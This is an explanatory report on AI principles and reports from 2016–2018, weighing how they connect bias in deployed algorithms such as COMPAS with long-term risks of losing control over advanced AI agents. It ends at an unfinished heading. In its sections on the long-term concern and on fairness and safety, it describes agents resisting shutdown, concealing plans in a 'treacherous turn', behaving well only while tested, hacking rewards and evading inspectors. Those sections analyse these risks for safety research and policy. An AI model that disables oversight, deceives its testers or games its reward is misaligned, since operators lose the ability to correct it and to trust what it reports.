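# AI principles and reports of 2016–2018 that addressed both deployed algorithms and future intelligent agents

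## The two concerns in 2016 and a test for joining them

AI principles are published statements, rarely law, about how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies, engineering societies and universities began to issue them in large numbers in 2016. Five of the best known, published from 2016 to 2018, covered two subjects. The first was software that already helped officials and firms make decisions about people. The second was AI far more capable than any that existed then, which people might fail to control. It is not obvious whether the drafters joined these subjects or only printed them in the same document.

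The Partnership on AI, founded by Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, published its eight tenets in September 2016. The White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with recommendations for federal agencies, in October. The IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 and a second a year later. The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements, came out of a conference in California in January 2017. The Université de Montréal opened the Montreal Declaration to public consultation in November 2017, and the declaration took its final form in December 2018.

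In this report, a deployed algorithm is a computer system that people already use to make or support decisions about other people. It can be simple, and it need not count as AI. Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task. General AI, or AGI, is at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The fairness concern is worry about bias, discrimination, opacity or lack of accountability in deployed algorithms. The long-term concern is worry about AI much more capable than what existed when the drafters wrote, including loss of human control. "Long-term" refers here to capability, not a date, though scholars dispute the label.

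### The fairness concern

The American newsroom ProPublica brought the fairness concern to a wide public in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*. *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe that rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The ratings are based on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and officials fill in the others from criminal records. The questions do not include race, but they do include whether a parent ever went to prison and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal".

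Courts acted on these scores. In Wisconsin, the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Northpointe's co-founder testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months, the sentence the judge thought he would probably have given without the scores. Zilly could not have checked the calculation because Northpointe treated it as proprietary.

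To find out whether the errors were evenly distributed, ProPublica's reporters obtained two years of COMPAS ratings from Broward County, Florida, where the sheriff's office used the tool mainly for pretrial release decisions. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the comparison, which covered 7,214 people with at least two years of later records. The reporters treated any rating above "low" as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

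| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but rated higher risk (false positives) | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Rearrested, but rated low risk (false negatives) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Rearrested, out of all rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It relied on predictive parity, shown in the table's last row, which means that similar shares of the Black and white defendants with a higher-risk label went on to reoffend.

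Both sides had their sums right. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the point, they were measuring different things, which cannot both be equal when the groups reoffend at different rates. A little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then the false-positive rate is

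p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the Broward data, p/(1 − p) is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If Northpointe had rebuilt COMPAS so that PPV and FNR were identical for both groups, Black defendants who did not reoffend would still have received the wrong label about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Engineers cannot remove this conflict without perfect prediction, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most. In addition, p is based on arrests, so heavier policing of one group raises it even where conduct is the same.

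Computer scientists had started on such questions before ProPublica made them famous. Hardt and Barocas convened a workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, on 12 December 2014 at the field's main conference in Montreal. The questions for participants, which NeurIPS still lists, included which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful and how to check an existing system against a policy. One participant reported in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, hardly anyone she knew of was doing so. The workshops continued, and by February 2018 they had grown into a separate conference in New York, as Benthall recounts in *Critical reflections on FAT* (2018).

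### The long-term concern

COMPAS produces a number and a judge decides what to do with it, but the long-term concern is mostly about systems that act. In AI research, an intelligent agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts in it. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the worrying kind of agent as one that identifies possible actions, uses a model of the world to predict their consequences, scores those consequences against a goal, and takes an action that scores at or near the top.

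The outcome then depends on the goal, and goals are hard to write down. The standard example is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. The designer wanted a clean floor, but the goal as written was the amount of dirt cleaned up. If the robot can also empty its container, its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, considered what would happen if the agent were far more capable than a vacuum cleaner. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument famous and proposed a "common good principle" that the Asilomar drafters would later echo. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already set out the core of the reasoning in two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence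 does not by itself bring better aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many different agents will pursue them. These aims include staying in operation and keeping the present goal intact, since an agent whose goal has changed will no longer work towards the old one.

An agent can resist correction without malice or fear of death, because being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose it expects to achieve an amount V of its goal if it keeps running and nothing if its operators switch it off. The operators will switch it off with probability q, and disabling the switch reduces what the agent achieves by c. Leaving the switch alone yields (1 − q)V on average, while disabling it yields V − c. The agent does better by disabling the switch whenever qV is greater than c, whatever V measures, whether clean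 floors, dirt or paperclips. A mistaken goal is worse than an ordinary software bug because the agent has a reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

In a passage from the book that circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While it is weak, it can please the sponsor only by being helpful and earning money. Once it is strong enough, it can achieve the goal better by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn. It matters for any rule about testing, because good conduct in early tests would be poor evidence of later conduct. An agent that foresaw its operators' objections might also hide its plan until they could no longer stop it.

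The inequality above assumes an agent that looks ahead, knows about the switch and has a goal not designed to make it indifferent to being switched off. GiveWell's staff, who took the risk seriously, listed other gaps in the argument. Developers might first build powerful tools that do not act as agents, and an agent with a faulty goal might tamper with its own scoring system and do nothing worse. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow later used decision theory to examine the convergence thesis and found that even agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, but it is far from showing that catastrophe is the likely outcome.

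By 2015 the concern had respected supporters. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but also Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the founders of DeepMind. The mildly worded letter calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and never mentions superintelligence. GiveWell's staff were unsure how many signatories thought they were endorsing work on loss of control.

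The research agenda attached to the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), contains stronger material. It set out short-term and long-term questions in separate parts. Under long-term control, it explained that a system pursuing a task has reason to avoid being deactivated or repurposed, and it recommended research on "corrigible" systems, which do not do this. It also quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers that had been sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", the rapid and sustained self-improvement of machines. In June 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated several of these worries as problems in ordinary machine learning.

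### Four relations and a deletion check

Both concerns were in circulation by the autumn of 2016, so any committee could put them into one document without connecting them. This report uses its own test for whether a document connects them, which is not taken from the five documents or the works above. The test distinguishes four relations between the concerns. An invented rule, "systems must be tested before release", can illustrate all four.

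Suppose a drafter writes two articles. If a system rates people, Article 4 requires developers to test it for unequal error rates before release. If a system approaches general AI, Article 19 requires them to test it for resistance to shutdown before release. Both articles may be excellent, but they are only listed side by side, because removing Article 19 would leave Article 4 unchanged.

The drafter might instead write, "Developers must test all AI systems before release to ensure that they are safe." This sentence joins the two concerns only in wording, because "safe" covers both a risk score and a superintelligence without indicating what a tester should look for in either. A test of COMPAS that Northpointe's co-founder and two colleagues published in 2009 could have met this requirement. They tested it on 2,328 people and reported 68 per cent accuracy, but did not examine whether some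 groups were more likely to be wrongly rated as higher risk. A developer of advanced agents could meet the same requirement with a run of good behaviour in the laboratory, which is the evidence that Bostrom distrusted.

Subordination ranks one concern above the other, as in "Developers must test systems for unequal error rates before release; tests for loss of control can wait until general AI is near." The order could just as well be reversed. A drafter who ranks the concerns has at least had to consider them together, and may have a good reason for the order, but ranking them does not make work on one useful for the other.

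Integration takes more work. The document has to state a method, duty or institution that serves both concerns, and explain why it does. For example:

> An outside body with the power to block a system's release must first test it for harms that the developer's own measure of success leaves out. The body compares errors between groups for systems that rate people, and checks whether operators can halt and alter agents. One body does both because in each case a developer can meet its target while causing harm that the target does not measure.

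The explanation may be wrong. A critic could reasonably object that comparing error tables is poor training for inspecting a system that behaves differently when inspected. This objection is possible only because the drafter gave a reason. Articles 4 and 19 contain no such reason, so nobody can challenge them in this way.

The deletion check helps to tell these cases apart. It removes everything about one concern to see whether the text on the other has to change. If the concerns are only listed side by side, the remaining text can stay as it is. If they share wording, there is nothing specific to remove, so the sentence stays the same. If one is subordinated to the other, the ranking disappears but the higher-ranked duty is unchanged. If they are integrated, the remaining text has to change. Without agents, the rule above loses its reason for having a single body, and the words "in each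 case" no longer refer to anything.

The check has to run in both directions, since text about future systems may depend on text about present ones without the reverse being true. The stated reason also has to be there, because a sentence may need changing even if it doesn't connect the two concerns, as with a cross-reference such as "see also Article 19" that would have to be deleted. A long document may pass in one chapter and fail in the next.

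The research priorities of 2015 are a good case on which to try the test. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark sorted the computer science in both the short-term and long-term parts under the headings of verification, validity, security and control. The long-term part refers back to the short-term part and explains why the earlier work is relevant. For example, methods for proving that software is free of certain bugs would also help with general AI. Deleting the short-term computer science would mean rewriting the long-term text, so the agenda does integrate work on self-driving cars with work on future agents. But it hardly covers fairness. It has no item on discriminatory algorithms, and it mentions race once, in a sentence about who might lose income through automation. Privacy, a related concern about present systems, has its own short-term item, but that item could be deleted without changing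 the text on long-term control. The published questions for Hardt and Barocas's workshop covered classifiers and discrimination but not agents that resist correction. The drafters who began work in 2016 could take either concern from an existing agenda, but neither agenda connected the two.

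## The White House report of October 2016

Over the summer of 2016 the White House gathered opinions on concerns about both deployed algorithms and future intelligent agents. On 12 October it published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. The council's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, formed that May, developed the report. Ed Felten, a computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, its executive secretary, later moved to the Partnership on AI. The report makes 23 numbered recommendations, most of them for federal agencies, and covers self-driving cars, jobs, weapons and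 education as well as the two concerns.

### Five workshops and 161 responses

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the consultation. It held five public workshops with universities and other partners, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. The workshops covered law and governance (Seattle, 24 May), AI for social good (Washington, 7 June), future applications (Palo Alto, 23 June), safety and control (Pittsburgh, 28 June) and social and economic effects (New York, 7 July). According to the National Science and Technology Council, justice and accountability were a common theme in Seattle, Washington and New York, while the call for better safety engineering came from the Pittsburgh workshop.

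Anyone could also comment in writing. White House OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words. It too separated the subjects, listing legal and governance questions under topic 1 and safety and control under topic 3. On 6 September White House OSTP (2016) released all 161 responses. The published file, White House OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), contains both a one-line joke about artificial overlords and research agendas with full bibliographies.

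Two professional societies were sceptical about superintelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had over 3,000 members, reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. It said that recent successes such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo had given a false impression that machines had general intelligence. ACM SIGAI, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It added that exaggerated beliefs about AI do harm in the present, because people who overrate AI may carelessly use it where they should not.

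Both societies took the problem of control seriously. The AAAI called safety research urgent and asked for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It also suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. It gave high-speed trading as an example of an arms race already under way. The AAAI argued that losing control of an AI system is "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system, so engineers could borrow from existing practice.

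The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the safety of highly capable AI, disagreed on this point. Andrew Critch, one of its researchers, accepted that some long-term problems have simpler versions in near-term systems and that working on those versions would help. But he warned that other serious problems "will not be apparent in near-term technologies". In his example from game theory, two AI systems could in principle coordinate with or threaten each other without any channel of communication, by simulating each other or proving theorems about each other's behaviour. Observing household robots would not reveal this possibility. Critch wrote that value alignment mattered much more in the long run than car accidents or malfunctioning robots, although he did not think public fear was warranted.

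MIRI's director, Nate Soares, sent a separate response. He argued that the danger was a mismatch between the programmed goal and the intended one, not machines waking up and rebelling as they do in films. He compared the problem of specifying the right goal to the difficulty of designing incentives for human employees or agents.

Bostrom replied for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford. He listed four topics that researchers could start work on immediately: overseeing systems when human feedback is scarce, making sure people can interrupt them, stopping them from gaming their rewards, and inferring what people want. He asked the federal government to fund this work. He called regulation "extremely premature and undesirable" as a response to long-term fears. Soares also recommended against broad regulation.

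The sceptics and those who were worried therefore wanted much the same thing from the federal government in 2016: research funding and no sweeping new rules. They disagreed about whether ordinary safety engineering would be enough.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national organisations, wrote in its response that systems trained on historical data can repeat the discrimination in that data even when their engineers mean well. It called for research on discrimination and said that independent review might be necessary, but did not mention superintelligence. Bostrom's response did not mention discrimination. The AAAI covered both, listing bias in data and methods as a research gap a few pages after its remarks on superintelligence. DataKind, a non-profit that finds volunteer data scientists for social projects, answered the question on safety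 and control by describing biased data and unaccountable designers.

### Where each concern stands in the text

| Pages | Subject | Numbered recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | General AI and superintelligence | None |
| 23–24 | Milestones on the way to general AI | 10, 11, 12 |
| 30–32 | Justice, fairness and accountability | 16, 17 |
| 32–34 | Safety and control | 19 |

On pages 7 and 8, the National Science and Technology Council defined general AI and said "a broad chasm" separated it from the narrow AI of the day. It described how machines might design better machines until people could no longer understand or control them, with human extinction as the worst outcome. It also attributed to many researchers a "more positive view" in which intelligent systems work as helpers and teammates. In a footnote, it added that explosive growth in machine intelligence may not be possible.

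The report returns to general AI on pages 23 and 24, in the chapter on research and workforce. Officials had asked researchers how government could recognise that general AI was approaching, and received three kinds of answer. Some researchers would look for a single system that could manage broad, loosely defined work, for example a robot that did all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Some would look for one method that replaced several separate ones. Others would look for a solution to a specific technical problem, usually transfer learning, in which a system trained on one task learns related tasks faster. The council recommended that its subcommittee watch for milestones and report to senior officials (Recommendation 10), that government monitor other countries (11), and that companies keep government informed (12). It recommended no action for officials to take once a milestone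 was reached.

The report's most specific material on present harm is in its pages on fairness. The council cited *Machine Bias* and a study by the research group Upturn that questioned predictive policing tools. It warned that a hiring model trained on biased past decisions would repeat them. It also described a photo-captioning system that labeled close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla", although its developers had found high overall accuracy in testing. In Recommendation 16, the council asked federal agencies to take "extra care" that systems used in consequential decisions about individuals are effective and fair. Recommendation 17 has more force because it applies to federal grants. The council asked agencies to review the terms of their grants to states and cities, so that AI bought with federal funds comes with evidence of fairness and enough transparency.

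The council was stricter about safety in the body of the report than in its recommendations. It wrote that if practitioners cannot reach justified confidence that a system is safe and controllable, the system "cannot and should not be deployed". The report has no equivalent sentence about systems whose fairness is in doubt. In Recommendation 19, which covers safety, the council only asked AI and safety professionals to keep building "a mature field of AI safety engineering", which is close to the AAAI's request.

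### Are fairness and safety related "at a technical level"?

The chapter that covers both subjects opens with the statement that "at a technical level, the challenges of fairness and safety are related." The National Science and Technology Council reasoned that in both cases practitioners try to avoid unintended consequences and to produce evidence that justifies other people's confidence in the system.

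This explanation is weak, since bridge builders and pharmacists do the same, but the report's examples make a better case. One comes from Moritz Hardt, co-organiser of the 2014 fairness workshop. Some online services require real names and use machine learning to detect false ones. A system might learn that a first name which occurs only once in the data is probably false, because people who invent names tend to choose fanciful ones. If a small ethnic group has its own set of first names, many of its members will have names that occur only once, and the system will wrongly classify those names as false.

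The report gives no figures for Hardt's example, so the following numbers are invented. A service has 10,000 accounts. Of these, 9,000 belong to members of a majority group with real names, 500 belong to members of a minority group with real names, and 500 have false names. Each group has 500 first names of its own, all equally popular, so names are equally varied in both groups. Of the false names, 400 are fanciful and unique, and 100 are ordinary names from the majority's list.

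A member of the minority has a unique name if none of the other 499 members shares it. The probability is (499/500)^499, or about 0.37. For a member of the majority, the exponent is at least 8,999 and the probability is practically zero.

| Invented data | Accounts | Flagged as false |
|---|---|---|
| Real names, majority group | 9,000 | 0 |
| Real names, minority group | 500 | about 184 |
| False names | 500 | 400 |

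The rule classifies 9,716 of 10,000 accounts correctly, or about 97 per cent. A rule that never flagged anyone would classify about 95 per cent correctly. A training process that rewards accuracy will therefore select the first rule, even though it wrongly flags more than a third of the minority and nobody in the majority. This happens even though the data represent the population correctly, and it doesn't require anyone involved to be prejudiced.

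The second example is the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. Amodei spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop, and the council quoted the paper's list of five problems at length. The robot might knock over a vase because cleaning is faster that way (negative side effects). It might game its reward (reward hacking). It has to respect people's wishes even when they cannot keep checking that it does, such as by throwing away sweet wrappers but not stray phones (scalable oversight). It should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

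Reward hacking is the closest match to Hardt's classifier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot earns one point for every minute its camera shows no mess. Over an hour, it earns 20 points if it spends the first 40 minutes cleaning, but 60 if it switches off its camera at the start.

Both designers gave their system a stand-in for a goal they could not measure directly. The classifier was scored on overall accuracy instead of on treating users correctly, and the robot was scored on a clean picture instead of a clean floor. In each case the option with the best score was not the one the designer would have chosen. This technical connection suggests a shared practice of looking for harms that the score leaves out. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave similar advice at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety, where he said developers should list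 the bad outcomes they can think of and build specialised tests for each. The council's report includes his advice in the pages on fairness, just before the photo-captioning case.

But the council never compared the classifier with the robot, which appear two pages apart under separate headings. The resemblance also has limits. With ten times as many accounts in the same proportions, the hypothetical classifier would flag fewer than one real member of the minority on average, because hardly anyone's name would still be unique. More data would fix the classifier, whereas a more capable robot would find more ways to earn points without cleaning. One of the paper's examples is a robot that hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. An inspector can compare a classifier's error rates between groups and trust the result, but a robot that avoids its inspectors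 makes the inspection unreliable. And in some disputes about fairness, including the one over COMPAS, people disagree about what the right outcome would be, so the problem is not only a poor choice of proxy.

A more basic limit on how far this claim connects the two concerns is that "safety" in this chapter means the safety of present and near-future machines. The council introduced it as a worry about AI that controls physical equipment, and drew comparisons with aircraft, power plants and bridges. The next chapter opens by mentioning "the long-term challenges of AI" separately from fairness and safety. So the council related fairness to the safety of household robots and vehicles, but not to superintelligence.

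The council had the material to go further in connecting practical problems with long-term risks. The report describes reward hacking and scalable oversight as practical problems with a household robot, and both were also on Bostrom's list of research for long-term risks. Critch had explained why the same work could serve both purposes, but the council quoted the paper without that explanation.

### The same policies whether or not the fears are justified

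The council dealt with superintelligence in a single paragraph on page 8. It concluded that fears about such systems "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. The argument has four steps:

1. Government should deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety in any case.
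2. Doing so, together with some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, is also the best way to prepare for the more speculative risks.
3. Government should therefore do almost the same things whether or not the fears are justified.
4. The fears should therefore have little effect on what government does now.

This argument is attractive because, if the two sets of policies really are the same, people who disagree about superintelligence can agree on what to fund without first settling their dispute. In 2016 it also had considerable support from people who might have been expected to resist it, including Bostrom and Soares, who wanted research and did not want broad regulation. Some of the report's recommendations would plainly be useful in both cases, such as hiring people with technical knowledge into senior positions at regulatory agencies (Recommendation 5).

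The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the council gave no argument for it. An agency that learns to test sentencing software may be better prepared for general AI, because it would have expert staff and some practice in demanding evidence from companies. But in the sentence on page 8, the council did not say which capacity would carry over, and Critch's response gave a reason to think that part of it would not. The council also listed "security, privacy, and safety" as examples of present risks, but not fairness. The list is only illustrative, but it omits fairness, so the council never explicitly claimed that work on discrimination would help anyone prepare for superintelligence.

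Even if fairness resembles near-term safety, and near-term safety prepares for long-term safety, it does not follow that fairness prepares for long-term safety, because each pair may have different things in common. Fairness and near-term safety might share a need for careful testing, while near-term and long-term safety might share a need for systems that do not resist being switched off.

Step 3 fails for several policies that were under discussion at the time, some of them in the council's own files.

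The simplest measure is to fund safety research. One response to the White House asked that at least 5 per cent of AI funding go to robustness, interpretability, value alignment and safety. The federal government was spending about $1.2 billion a year on unclassified AI research, so 5 per cent would have been about $60 million. Some of this research would be useful whether or not fears about future AI are justified, since everyone benefits from robust and understandable systems. The rest, on aligning systems far more advanced than those of 2016, would be much more valuable if the fears are justified. The council's advice on "investing in research on longer-term capabilities" gives no amount, so a government could follow it by spending either $1 million or $100 million.

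The same response recommended that government encourage the designers of highly advanced AI to cooperate, so that they would not cut corners on safety in a race. A government that saw no danger in such systems would have less reason to discourage a race and might welcome one.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed research on how to detect hidden, powerful AI systems from the energy, computer chips and network capacity they use. He proposed this because he feared that companies would use conversational AI to steer the economic and political decisions of hundreds of millions of people, not because superintelligence might run out of control. He wanted transparency rules that government could enforce. His proposal therefore has some value even if superintelligence is not a threat, but the case for searching out every large system is far stronger if one such system could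 cause a catastrophe.

In Recommendation 13 of the report, the council asked for more basic and long-term research on AI, and it expected the extra money to bring "faster progress". It quoted the president's chief economist, Jason Furman, who said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is good if fears about controlling AI are unfounded, but it leaves less time to solve the control problem if they are justified. In that case, a careful government would at least want to know whether safety research was keeping up.

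These cases don't affect most of the 23 recommendations, so "almost exactly the same" was a fair description of the council's list, though a less fair one of the policies it could have chosen. The list was also partly a response to the fears. Under Recommendations 10 to 12, officials would watch for the approach of general AI, in part to catch early signs of what people feared, although economists would want such information too.

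Step 4 adds a judgement about timing. Waiting is safe if officials will have at least as many years of warning as they need to prepare a safeguard. President Obama took this view in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If general intelligence took three decades or five to arrive, he said, then "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work something out. Critch thought preparation would take many years, since a new field of research is slow to build, and concluded that the work had to start immediately.

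"Little impact" is therefore defensible only if the warning will be long or if early action would achieve almost nothing. A low probability of disaster is not enough. With a hypothetical loss of $1 trillion, one year's spending of $60 million would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of that loss by 0.006 percentage points. The research might not have achieved even that, given how little anyone knew in 2016 about controlling advanced systems, but the council did not make that argument. It did say that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence, which is a more careful position than its better-known "little impact" sentence.

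### Objections from both sides

MIRI, the organisation with most reason to complain about the report, called it "very promising" and its policy recommendations on general AI "reasonable". It also told its readers that the White House recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges. That wording comes from the paragraph on page 8, but such research is not among the report's 23 numbered recommendations. The closest is Recommendation 13, which is about research that takes a long time to produce results and does not single out safety.

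MIRI's satisfaction is easier to understand given what others had submitted. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had told the White House that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce had dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding of what AI is. After such submissions, it was a gain that an official document spent two pages treating the possibility seriously and promised to watch for milestones.

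The responses were all written before the report came out, but they also contain objections that apply to it. The most damaging from the long-term side is Critch's. He warned that a purely near-sighted approach would leave people unprepared for problems that near-term systems do not show. The council adopted a mostly near-sighted approach, with a clause on research.

People concerned with present systems had different objections. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the government, complained that "hysteria" about killer robots was drowning out more legitimate ethical concerns. Another response criticized "sociotechnical blindness", the habit of discussing AI as if it developed without human decisions. It argued that people choose what research to fund, what to connect to a machine and where to use it, and that talk of future autonomous machines obscures their role. The council's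 account of the intelligence explosion, in which systems build better systems "and so on", is open to this criticism, but its pages on fairness are not, because they discuss judges, employers and agencies.

The report also did little to answer the Leadership Conference's request for independent review. Recommendation 16 makes the agency that uses a system responsible for taking extra care with it. The council described ways for outsiders to examine a system, such as testing it with made-up cases and observing the results, but did not recommend requiring anyone to allow this.

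### The twenty-year forecast in 2026

The argument for waiting rested on a forecast that general AI was a long way off. In the report's introductory letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to that of humans within 20 years. The main text gives a vaguer forecast, that general AI is "at least decades" away, and presents it as the consensus of private-sector experts.

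The forecast fitted poorly with evidence in the same document. On page 23 the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. If "very unlikely" means a probability of 10 per cent or less by 2036, anyone in that half who agreed with Holdren and Smith would have had to assign at least 40 percentage points to the four years after 2036. It is hard to think of a reason to believe this. The council reasonably called the survey's predictions highly uncertain. It also cited a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which should have weakened its confidence in a distant date as much as in a near one.

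Ten years later, part of the forecast has held up. Machines now equal or exceed people at more and more tasks, as Holdren and Smith expected, and they have reached some of the milestones. The council's example of transfer learning was a system that could learn to translate English into Spanish and then use that knowledge to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single language model can now do all of this and write software.

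The report defines general AI as a system that performs at a person's level "across the full range of cognitive tasks". A system can translate and write software well without meeting that definition, so the council could still prove right about the date.

Holdren and Smith's confidence that general AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 was hard to justify in 2016, because expecting a long wait is not by itself enough to support that forecast. A hypothetical forecaster more cautious than the researchers in the survey might give even odds that general AI will arrive between late 2026 and late 2050. If that probability is spread evenly over the 24 years, the chance of arrival before October 2036 is about 21 per cent, twice what "very unlikely" would allow on the reading above. Their confidence is harder to justify now that machines have passed a milestone on the council's list with ten years of the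 forecast left.

The progress since 2016 affects the policy argument more than the technical one, since Hardt's classifier and the cleaning robot resemble each other as much as they did then. A government can leave the contested safeguards for later if it expects decades of warning, but not if it may have only a few years and the safeguards take longer than that to prepare. The council partly planned for this by asking for regular reports on milestones, but it did not say what officials should do once milestones were reached, as some now have been.

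### Applying the test

The report treats superintelligence and fairness largely separately. Removing superintelligence would cut a few paragraphs on pages 7 and 8 and much of the discussion of milestones. It would not affect Recommendations 16 and 17, on fairness, or the statement that fairness and safety are related, which concerns near-term safety. Removing everything on bias and accountability would mean cutting that statement and renaming a chapter, but the paragraph on superintelligence could stay unchanged because its examples of present risks do not include fairness.

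One subcommittee was to deal with both present and future systems. It would watch for general AI and, under Recommendation 4, bring together the people who use AI across government and help them share good practice. Since it would know both how agencies were using algorithms and how fast the technology was moving, it might have been a good place to connect concerns about the two. The council did not explain why one body should do both jobs, and the recommendation does not mention fairness.

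Under the definitions used here, the White House report subordinates long-term concerns to present ones. The council wrote that fears of superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI", reasoning that work on present risks builds the capacity to handle later ones. This reasoning begins to integrate the two concerns. To complete the integration, the council would have had to include fairness among the present risks and explain what an agency learns from checking a risk score that it could apply to a system able to resist being switched off.

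## The Partnership on AI tenets

On 28 September 2016, two weeks before the White House published its report, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, with Google's AI company DeepMind in a leading role. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that each of the five would have a seat on a ten-member board, and that people from universities and non-profits would fill the rest. The Partnership planned to conduct research and recommend best practices, but not to lobby governments. Its first co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. In *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, Conn (2016) quotes Bostrom, who found it "encouraging" that the industry had taken the initiative.

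### The text

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* page lists eight statements that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". In paraphrase, members:

1. seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible;
2. inform the public, listen to it and answer its questions;
3. study and discuss openly how AI affects ethics, society, the economy and the law;
4. believe that AI research and development should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders;
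5. involve businesses, so that the Partnership understands the concerns of particular industries;
6. work to maximise the benefits of AI and address its challenges;
7. believe it is important that people can understand and interpret how AI systems operate;
8. strive for cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

Tenet 6, the longest, has five parts. Members work to protect privacy and security, respect the interests of everyone AI may affect, keep researchers socially responsible, and make the technology robust and reliable. They also oppose uses that would violate human rights.

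The tenets do not use the words "bias", "discrimination" or "fairness", nor "general AI", "superintelligence" or "safety". "Inequality" appears once, in the sentence above the tenets, as a problem that AI might help to solve. Accountability appears in tenet 4, but applies to "AI research and development efforts", not to a court or company that uses a finished system to make decisions about people.

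The founders knew about both concerns. The announcement listed fairness among the subjects for research. In *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, published by the news site Xconomy, Horvitz said that designers often do not notice hidden biases in their data until someone points out a bad decision. According to the article, he had also organised a study, as president of the AAAI around 2009, in which AI researchers assessed the likelihood of superintelligence. Lawyers may have contributed to the omissions. Horvitz saw signs of "some legal review" of what the words would mean for business while the companies were drafting the tenets, though he did not think anyone felt that the final wording was a compromise.

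### What the wording commits a member to

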